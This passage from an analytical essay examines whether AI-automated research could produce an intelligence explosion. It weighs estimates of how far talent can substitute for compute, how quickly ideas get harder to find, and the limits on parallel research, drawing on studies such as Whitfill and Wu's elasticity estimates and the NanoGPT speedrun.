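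The opposite objection is that a burst this large is effectively a takeoff. Three years of progress corresponds to a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, and six years to a millionfold increase. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a workforce of 30,000 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people would become 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion even if progress slowed afterwards.

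The slowdown still matters in practice, for example to how far a leading company pulls ahead. In the first year of the median simulation, progress averages about four times today's pace, so a rival following the same path three months behind trails by about a year of progress at today's pace. By the third year, the same three-month delay amounts to only about six weeks of progress at today's pace. In a takeoff that kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing.

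## How far talent can stand in for experiments

Whether AI progress stalls, speeds up for a while or takes off depends first on how far talent can replace experiments. It depends especially on whether important ideas must be tested at close to the scale of the largest training runs.

### Reading the elasticity from company budgets

The elasticity of substitution (σ) affects how strongly companies respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Nobody can observe σ itself, so in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use this response to produce the first direct estimate of σ for AI research.

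For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is experimental compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises about threefold when σ is 0.5 and a hundredfold when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 firm-years (each is one company in one year) between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's records of notable models and compute prices from the rates cloud companies charge for chips. Some wages came from financial statements, and they pieced together the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They compared each company only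 with itself in other years, so permanent differences between the companies don't affect the result.

When the input is raw compute, σ is 2.58, which makes talent and compute strong substitutes. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9. When the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the range is about −0.9 to 0.7 (0.7 is the figure for US manufacturing), so the estimate is effectively zero. If σ is zero, extra talent adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

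### Why the same records give opposite answers

Compute became cheaper during those years, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a test at 1% of the size of the largest run costs a hundred times as much as before.

Now suppose the company responds by buying a thousand times as much experimental compute. Each calculation has become cheaper and the company has bought far more of them, as we would expect if compute can replace talent. But the added compute is only enough to run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, and each now costs a hundred times as much. Buying the same number at that higher price suggests the company can't do without these experiments, however many researchers it hires.

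Both descriptions fit the same purchases, so we can't tell from company budgets which one is right. That depends on whether a test on a small model is still useful once the best models are much larger.

### The assumed ratio behind both estimates

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. They warn that if the true ratio changed a lot, the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

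The assumption that experimental compute is a fixed share of training compute also changes what the second estimate measures. That estimate compares firm-years after adjusting for training compute, which leaves only headcount to vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that a 10% rise in wages relative to chip prices went with about 1% more staff. A company able to replace staff with experiments should have employed fewer people. But AI companies were growing quickly throughout this period and may have kept hiring for reasons that had little to do with relative prices.

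Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have made little difference, but it moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. The argument is weak because they calculated experimental compute from training compute. Any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation, so adding training compute would shift the estimate even if raw compute were the right input.

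Later evidence suggests that a third is far too low. According to Denain and Wu's figures, experiments, broadly defined, cost more than nine times as much as final training runs at OpenAI in 2024, about three times as much at MiniMax and seven times at Z.ai. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because The Information's report used OpenAI's own categories. Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

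If the true ratio was always nine instead of a third, the constant in the equation changes but σ stays the same. The estimates of σ are wrong only if the ratio rose or fell as chips became cheaper relative to staff. For example, if it rose tenfold while the relative price changed a hundredfold, the true σ would be 0.5 higher than estimated.

The ratio does seem to change. Epoch AI found that the final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise by about 80% that year, to about $9 billion. These changes came just after the period the data cover, but similar ones may have happened earlier.

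### How the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
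| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but with different compute prices the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89, which makes talent and compute complements. Even so, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 caps progress at about 300 times today's pace, so a takeoff could go a long way before compute held it back. The near-frontier estimate never rises above 0.13, but every version of it relies on the same assumed ratio.

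The last row addresses the possibility that researchers become better at using compute. A company may then both pay them more and give them more chips, which would look like substitution even if relative prices had no effect. Local wages for skilled workers affect what a company has to pay but are unlikely to change how AI research works. Using them to isolate changes in pay made little difference.

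Better algorithms also affect the raw-compute estimate of σ, because they get more out of each calculation and so made the effective price of compute fall faster than chip prices. If algorithms improved as quickly as chips became cheaper relative to wages, σ should be about 1.8 instead of 2.58. This correction moves the estimate closer to 1 but can't take it below 1.

A more basic limitation is that the data measure talent by headcount, so they can't show how well faster thinking would replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

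### Why better algorithms may not allow more near-frontier tests

Suppose a company trains its largest model on 10,000 chips and sets aside another 1,000 for experiments. A test 1% the size of the largest run takes 100 chips, so the company can run ten at once. If algorithmic efficiency then doubles, a test model as capable as the previous ones needs only 50 chips, so the company could run 20 tests at once.

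But the company will probably use the better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same 10,000 chips. A test at 1% of that run still takes 100 chips, so the company can still run only ten tests. The number of tests also stays the same when a company buys more chips and enlarges its training runs and experiments in proportion.

The company could instead pause making its largest models more capable. It could then train a model as good as the current one on 5,000 chips and run 20 tests at 1% of that size. It would not get smarter AI researchers until it resumed, but its existing ones would need less compute to run. The number of near-frontier tests is therefore partly a choice, though a company racing others may find it hard to choose more tests over a better model.

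All of this matters only if tests have to grow along with the largest models, which depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller models.

### What small runs can predict

Researchers extrapolate by training a series of small models, measuring how performance improves with size, and extending the trend. This tends to work when a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Extrapolation is harder when the saving grows with size, because a small difference between two trends becomes large over a long extrapolation.

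According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most past progress was of the harder kind. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pre-training became about 3,400 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at the scale of 2023 training runs. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency: the switch from the LSTM design to the transformer, and a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training text. In a run of 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency might have improved only about 20-fold.

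The experiments behind these results were tiny, which suggests that researchers may not need large tests to find large improvements. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and finished their final experiments in three days on eight old chips. The transformer's advantage was clear even at this scale. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the transformer's avoidable error by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%.

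The small runs were much worse at predicting the size of the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, their estimate of total progress ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Either gain would be valuable to a company, so a precise figure may not matter when one design is far better. It matters more when two designs look almost equally good.

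Extrapolation has also misled researchers. In 2020, a group at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to divide compute between larger models and more text, and recommended putting most of it into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. OpenAI's rule had worked well at the sizes the group tested but wasted more and more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, following it would have required 3.7 times as much compute as following DeepMind's.

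Lack of compute was only part of the problem. Later researchers found that the OpenAI group had left some parameters out of its count and had used a warm-up period (a gentle start to training) that didn't suit small models. More careful researchers might have found the right rule without larger runs, so talent could have replaced at least some of the missing compute.

Testing improvements one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they expected a total gain of 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Researchers therefore have to test combinations, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Better judgement about which changes will overlap could make many of these tests unnecessary.

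Some kinds of research may be impossible to do on small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) discusses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. The method rewards a model for correct answers, so it can't work on a model too weak to find any. Forethought thinks the method's benefits probably grow with scale but found no conclusive evidence that they do.

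Small tests can also favour the wrong method. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. A team with only small runs would have kept the filter. Some methods may look worse in small runs and better in large ones, and such a team would never discover them.

### Whether the past favours large-scale ideas

Even if researchers can find an idea on a small model, they may need large training runs to benefit from it. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. On that estimate, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

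Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further doesn't increase C until the company gets more compute. Under this formula, even a huge improvement in algorithms couldn't produce a lasting takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

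But companies may have found mostly large-scale ideas because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have five times as much compute next year has little reason to search for methods that suit a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might focus instead on getting more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, judging from the past would underestimate what talent could achieve on fixed chips. This idea is hard to test with historical data because no leading company has gone long without adding compute.

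Forethought gives another reason to be careful about extending past trends. If each increase in scale makes new kinds of improvement possible, a takeoff that began with much more compute than companies have today could use ideas that earlier researchers couldn't test. There might be more or fewer of these ideas than in the past.

### Ten years of scarcer large tests

In Forethought's reply to Epoch AI, Davidson argues partly from the observation that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Results from Gundlach and colleagues weaken this argument, because they show that measured efficiency can keep rising without new ideas. Discovery could therefore have slowed without the usual measures showing it. If researchers had discovered nothing after the modern transformer and simply trained it on more compute every year, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept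 growing, because it makes better use of scale. Measured against the LSTM, a recent type of transformer shows apparent progress of about 63% a year. When Gundlach and colleagues compare the same models with the standard transformer instead, they find a constant twofold advantage and no progress.

Records of how researchers found past improvements avoid this problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. Half of them could still have been developed if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

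The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. Over five years at these rates, the compute needed for an innovation rises 32-fold and the largest training run grows about 3,000-fold. As a fraction of the largest run's compute, the requirement therefore falls to about a hundredth of what it was. This is probably the best historical evidence that tests don't have to grow as fast as the largest models.

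It is less clear how much progress small tests alone could have produced. Barnett's figure gives minor adjustments and major advances equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to a few innovations. If the half of innovations that needed more compute included the most valuable ones, a company limited to small tests would have made far less than half the progress. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but that conclusion depends on how evenly the gains are spread across innovations.

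### Muon, a discovery from small runs

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what researchers can achieve with very little compute. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In June 2024 this took 45 minutes, and within two years contributors had cut the time to under three minutes. At about $2 an hour for each chip, a three-minute run costs less than a dollar.

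One of the most important improvements was Muon, a new optimiser. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual choice, Adam, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the adjustment, so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. The contest let researchers compare the two optimisers many times under the same conditions with little compute.

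Muon also worked on far larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. But the company first had to deal with an instability that appeared in larger runs, where some of the model's internal values grew too large. Although small tests were enough to develop the idea, larger ones were needed to expose this problem, which could have ruined an expensive training run.

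Optimisers may be an unusually favourable case for small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and an older optimiser hardly changed with model size, so small tests are more informative about optimisers than about designs like the transformer. Also, Muon spread because people had already noticed its success, so we can't tell from its example how many promising speedrun tricks failed on larger models.

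The speedrun also suggests that progress on small runs can be fast when people aim for it. Its runs take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, the same scale at which Forethought calculated a 155-fold gain over eight years. That rate would give about a 3.5-fold gain in two years, whereas the speedrun achieved a gain of at least 15-fold. This comparison overstates the speedrun's advantage, because some of its gains came from a slow starting point and from tuning that suits only this contest. Still, the result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that researchers would find more small-scale improvements if they had more reason to look.

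Experiments cost far more relative to labour at the frontier than in the speedrun. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour, which would pay for about 3,000 test runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of training and the rental price imply that the final run cost about $400 million. A test using 1% of that compute would cost about $4 million. Good judgement about which tests to run is worth far more at the frontier, but researchers there also have far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

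### Experiments that could narrow the range

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill suggest that companies or funders could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and see how much each achieves. This would avoid a problem with company records, which is that the most productive teams may get the most chips. They also want more tests of whether improvements found in small runs hold in large ones. They acknowledge that a full test at the frontier would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

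Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that would vary talent as well as compute. This would be expensive, and a company couldn't give a team a thousand times as many people, but it could give the team a thousand times as many AI agents. At that ratio, the competing formulas predict very different results. But a thousand copies of the same model may all have the same ideas, so the experiment might measure the agents' lack of variety instead of the effect of scarce compute.

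The speedrun is already a testing ground for such work. METR (2026) reports that AI agents had received credit for four recent contributions by April 2026. The AI company Prime Intellect let agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents beat the best human result, which is evidence that AI can do the work. But they ran so many experiments that we can learn little from the result about whether AI can do it with less compute.

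Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later set of trials that comes closer to the proposed design. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 chips for up to eight days. The trials therefore compare different levels of talent on similar hardware. To estimate σ, the organisers would also have to vary the number of chips. They could then repeat the experiment on larger models to see whether extra talent becomes less useful as each test requires more compute.

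When agents stop making progress, a shortage of compute may not be the cause. In METR's speedrun trial, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of combined spending on agents and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think the agents had run out of ideas that were easy for them to find. If so, more chips would have helped little, but better agents might have kept finding improvements.

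The cheapest proposal is to survey research managers about how many times faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute are complements, the product of the first two answers will be smaller than the third, because each input is worth more when the other grows too. The table shows the answers predicted by the CES function, assuming equal weights and no losses from working in parallel.

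| σ | Twice the talent | Twice the compute | Product of the two | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2 |

A survey could therefore detect an elasticity near zero, which is what Whitfill and Wu found for near-frontier experiments. If they were right, managers should say that doubling their staff alone would achieve almost nothing. But no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.7 from one of 1, and managers have no experience with the more extreme ratios of staff to compute at which the answers would clearly differ.

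Companies could also help by publishing records they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on experimental compute by research area and over time, separate counts of researchers and engineers, and algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales. The spending figures would replace the assumption that experiments always use a third as much compute as training. If companies also disclosed the size of each experiment, outsiders could check how often ideas that worked in small runs failed in large ones.

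## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than talent grows

Plentiful compute would not guarantee a takeoff. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that AI companies have already made. Progress can keep accelerating only if talent grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

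### Why the threshold is 1

Dividing both sides of the earlier feedback equation by algorithmic efficiency, A, gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ

F is research effort, θ sets the scale and λ again allows for the effort lost when researchers work in parallel. The exponent β (beta) equals 1−φ and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

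Suppose compute is no obstacle and AI does all the research, so that talent doubles whenever A does. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β) because ideas get harder to find, and by 2^λ because talent doubles. The combined factor is 2^(λ−β), which is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly it accelerates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is also 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

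### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tracked research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, in several industries and found it falling in all of them. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

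A takeoff is possible even if research productivity falls. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of chip researchers doubled about four times and chip density doubled about 21 times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers (r ≈ 5). If AI systems had been doing that research, and every doubling of chip density had doubled their number, progress would have accelerated.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, and 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. If λ = 1, r is 5 for chips, about 0.2 for corn and 0.3 for the economy, so corn and the economy look much less promising than chips. AI research could be on either side of the threshold, depending on which of these it resembles.

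The figure for the economy is less secure than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the model to the same data and obtained an r of about 0.25. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen together so steadily that 66 years of data gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The paper couldn't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, so the estimate of r is useful only to someone who already believes that researchers drive growth.

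### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
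| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because its data are by far the best. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure its strength whenever they improve it and record how many tests they run each day. From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this shortcut works only if efficiency and the number of tests have both settled into steady growth. A model fitted to the full record gives an r of 0.83.

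An r of 0.83 would mean a very gradual slowdown. With the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the last, so the tenth takes 1.7 times as long as the first. The estimate also includes the returns to running more tests, which need compute, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the developers had far more ideas but could run no more tests.

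For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which isn't enough to determine λ and β separately. They therefore started from very broad assumptions, under which r could be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and updated them using that one rate. They also assumed that steady growth was the typical case, which would explain why their results are close to those of the shortcut. In computer vision, the shortcut gives 1.45 and the full method gives 1.44. If the shortcut were as far off there as it was in chess, the true figure would be about 0.5.

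The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

### Estimates for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated these estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each subfield and research output by the average improvement in software efficiency. Like the earlier estimates, theirs assume steady progress, because nobody has a detailed record of software quality over time.

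Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both include values at which progress would slow down.

These results make a takeoff look more likely than not if compute is no obstacle. But the three estimates use the same method and similar data, so they are likely to share errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

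### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averages across the three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency. The next three then take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

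For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues say that the calculation doesn't account for shortages of compute or data. But it is conservative in assuming that the first doubling happens at today's pace, since the arrival of millions of AI researchers would probably shorten that doubling too. If the first doubling took one month, all nine would take less than four months.

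The estimate of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to give good separate estimates of λ and β. They hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months with λ at 1.40, 23 months with λ at 1, and 44 months with λ at ½. Progress accelerates in all three cases, but society would have very different amounts of time to respond.

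The formula also unrealistically predicts infinite progress less than two months after the ninth doubling. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. His model would prevent an instant leap, but it is even harder to estimate.

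### Putting compute back

With a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is higher. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where 1−γ is labour's share, so the condition for a takeoff becomes:

r × labour's share > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate the shares of labour and compute from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. On these figures, compute's share is 59%. It rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include stock-based pay and define research spending more broadly. They settle on about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour and cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value.

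| r | Effective returns if labour's share is one third | Labour's share needed for a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate) | 0.40 | 83% |
| 1.39 (from the average exponents) | 0.46 | 72% |
| 1.9 (highest central estimate) | 0.63 | 53% |
| 3.2 (top of the language-model interval) | 1.07 | 31% |

All the central estimates are now well below 1, and would be even if labour's share were 41%, the highest figure the budget supports. A takeoff remains possible only near the top of the interval for language models.

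After the correction, with the same λ and β, each doubling takes 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less time. The first three take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, so in 17 months the company completes two doublings instead of nine.

Progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose the arrival of AI researchers immediately makes progress ten times as fast, so that efficiency first doubles in two weeks. Even if each doubling then takes 46% longer than the last, the first six take between eight and nine months and raise efficiency 64-fold. The seventh takes more than four months, about as long as a doubling takes today.

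The correction depends on two assumptions about compute. One is that labour's share stays at a third however abundant talent becomes. That share would rise if talent and compute were substitutes, and fall towards zero if they were complements.

The other assumption is that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If r is 1.9, a takeoff becomes possible again once each doubling of A lets the same chips do at least 22% more experimental work, or 68% more if r is 1.2. A company whose researchers can learn enough from small models might achieve this, but one that depends on near-frontier experiments would not.

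### Why the true r could be lower

Compute grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains that the estimates attribute to research may have needed larger training runs. Forethought cites two estimates of how long training efficiency in computer vision took to double, 9 months from Epoch AI and 16 months from OpenAI. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so its figure is less likely to include gains that appear only at scale. Using 16 months instead of 9 would lower r from about 1.4 to 0.8, before any correction for compute's share.

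A similar correction for language models lowers r from 1.9 to about 1. It uses the earlier estimate that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, instead of every seven, if training runs had stayed small.

The number of papers may also be a poor measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill use it as a measure of talent and compute together. If it tracks only talent, the estimates leave out the faster growth of compute and are too high. At the growth rates they give for OpenAI, correcting this would lower the estimate of 1.9 to about 1.4, and multiplying that by labour's one-third share would give less than 0.5.

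### Why it could be higher

Paper counts also miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. That idea draws heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, r is higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill think this is likely for their separate estimate based on OpenAI's staff and compute, because universities' resources have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If the missing research grew faster, r is lower than estimated.

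The estimates may also understate output. They mostly measure the efficiency of pre-training and leave out improvements in post-training, scaffolding and the speed of running models. Forethought suggests that including these gains might double r, and that including new capabilities might double it again.

With both adjustments, the central estimates rise to between 4.8 and 7.6. Multiplying by labour's one-third share lowers them to between 1.6 and 2.5, which is enough for a takeoff. With only one adjustment, the final estimates are between 0.8 and 1.3, on both sides of the threshold. These adjustments are rough judgements, and they would overstate r if the paper counts left out some of the people who produced the extra gains. But they are large enough to reverse the conclusion, and nobody has measured them well.

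Past progress may also have been faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed in their calculation for OpenAI. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which would raise r in that calculation from 0.96 to about 1.6. Accounting for labour's one-third share would then reduce r to about 0.5.

The threshold of 1 assumes that talent doubles when A does. Chan and colleagues point out that talent could grow faster if better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. With compute fixed and labour's share at one third, a takeoff would require each doubling of A to multiply talent by about 3 if r is 1.9, and by almost 6 if r is 1.2.

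## More, better and faster researchers, and the compute they run on

So far a single number, L, has stood for talent. But a company can increase its talent by employing more researchers, better ones or ones who think faster, and a shortage of compute may limit each differently. When chips are scarce, extra researchers mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. Better researchers choose more useful experiments, so the company learns more from the same chips. Faster researchers have the next experiment ready as soon as the last one ends. AI could provide all three kinds of improvement, but AI researchers also need chips to run on.

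### More researchers

Discovering the same algorithm a second time adds little value, unlike building a second car. The exponent λ accounts for this duplication, but if compute is no obstacle, enough researchers can still achieve any rate of progress. With λ = ½, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the formula, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results:

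effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs) and (the amount that current methods can use at once)

If a company can coordinate at most 10,000 researchers, a million will achieve no more until it finds a better way to organise them. Anthropic's agent teams, in which AI agents coordinate their work on a project, are one attempt to raise that limit.

The table shows why it matters how quickly the limit rises. It assumes that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does, that each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, and that the company starts at the limit.

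| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6, 4.5, 3.4 | Takeoff at the usual pace |
| 60% | 6, 5.6, 5.3 | Slower takeoff |
| 50% | 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 20% | 6, 7.5, 9.4 | Slowdown |

Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises in AI research. Without that measurement, finding that r (the returns to research effort) is above 1 is no longer enough to predict a takeoff on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

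AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once. Copies of the same model also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Today's AI researchers think much more alike than people do, though companies may eventually be able to train them to differ more than people do.

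Parallel agents have already done well on at least one problem. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an AI safety question, roughly how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents worked separately and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

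A comparison like this can't show when extra agents start repeating one another's work. To find that out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. The speedrun's history might also help. A large group could have found the improvements all at once if they work independently, but not if each depends on earlier ones.

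### Better researchers

In the survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that replacing median researchers with top ones would make progress six times as fast. With equal weights on talent and compute, a company that wanted the same speed-up from median researchers would need 36 times as many of them if ρ = 0 and about 100 times as many if ρ = −0.2. If ρ = −0.4, no number would be enough. So if the guess is right, either the best researchers are worth dozens of median ones, or they also get more out of each chip. The second explanation is easy to believe, because a researcher with good judgement avoids experiments that would teach the company little. In that case, better researchers reduce the shortage of compute, which extra researchers of the same quality can't do.

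Still, this is only the median of eight guesses. The best researchers may also seem better than they are because they get the most promising projects and the most chips, which a company can't give to everyone.

### How good AI's research judgement is

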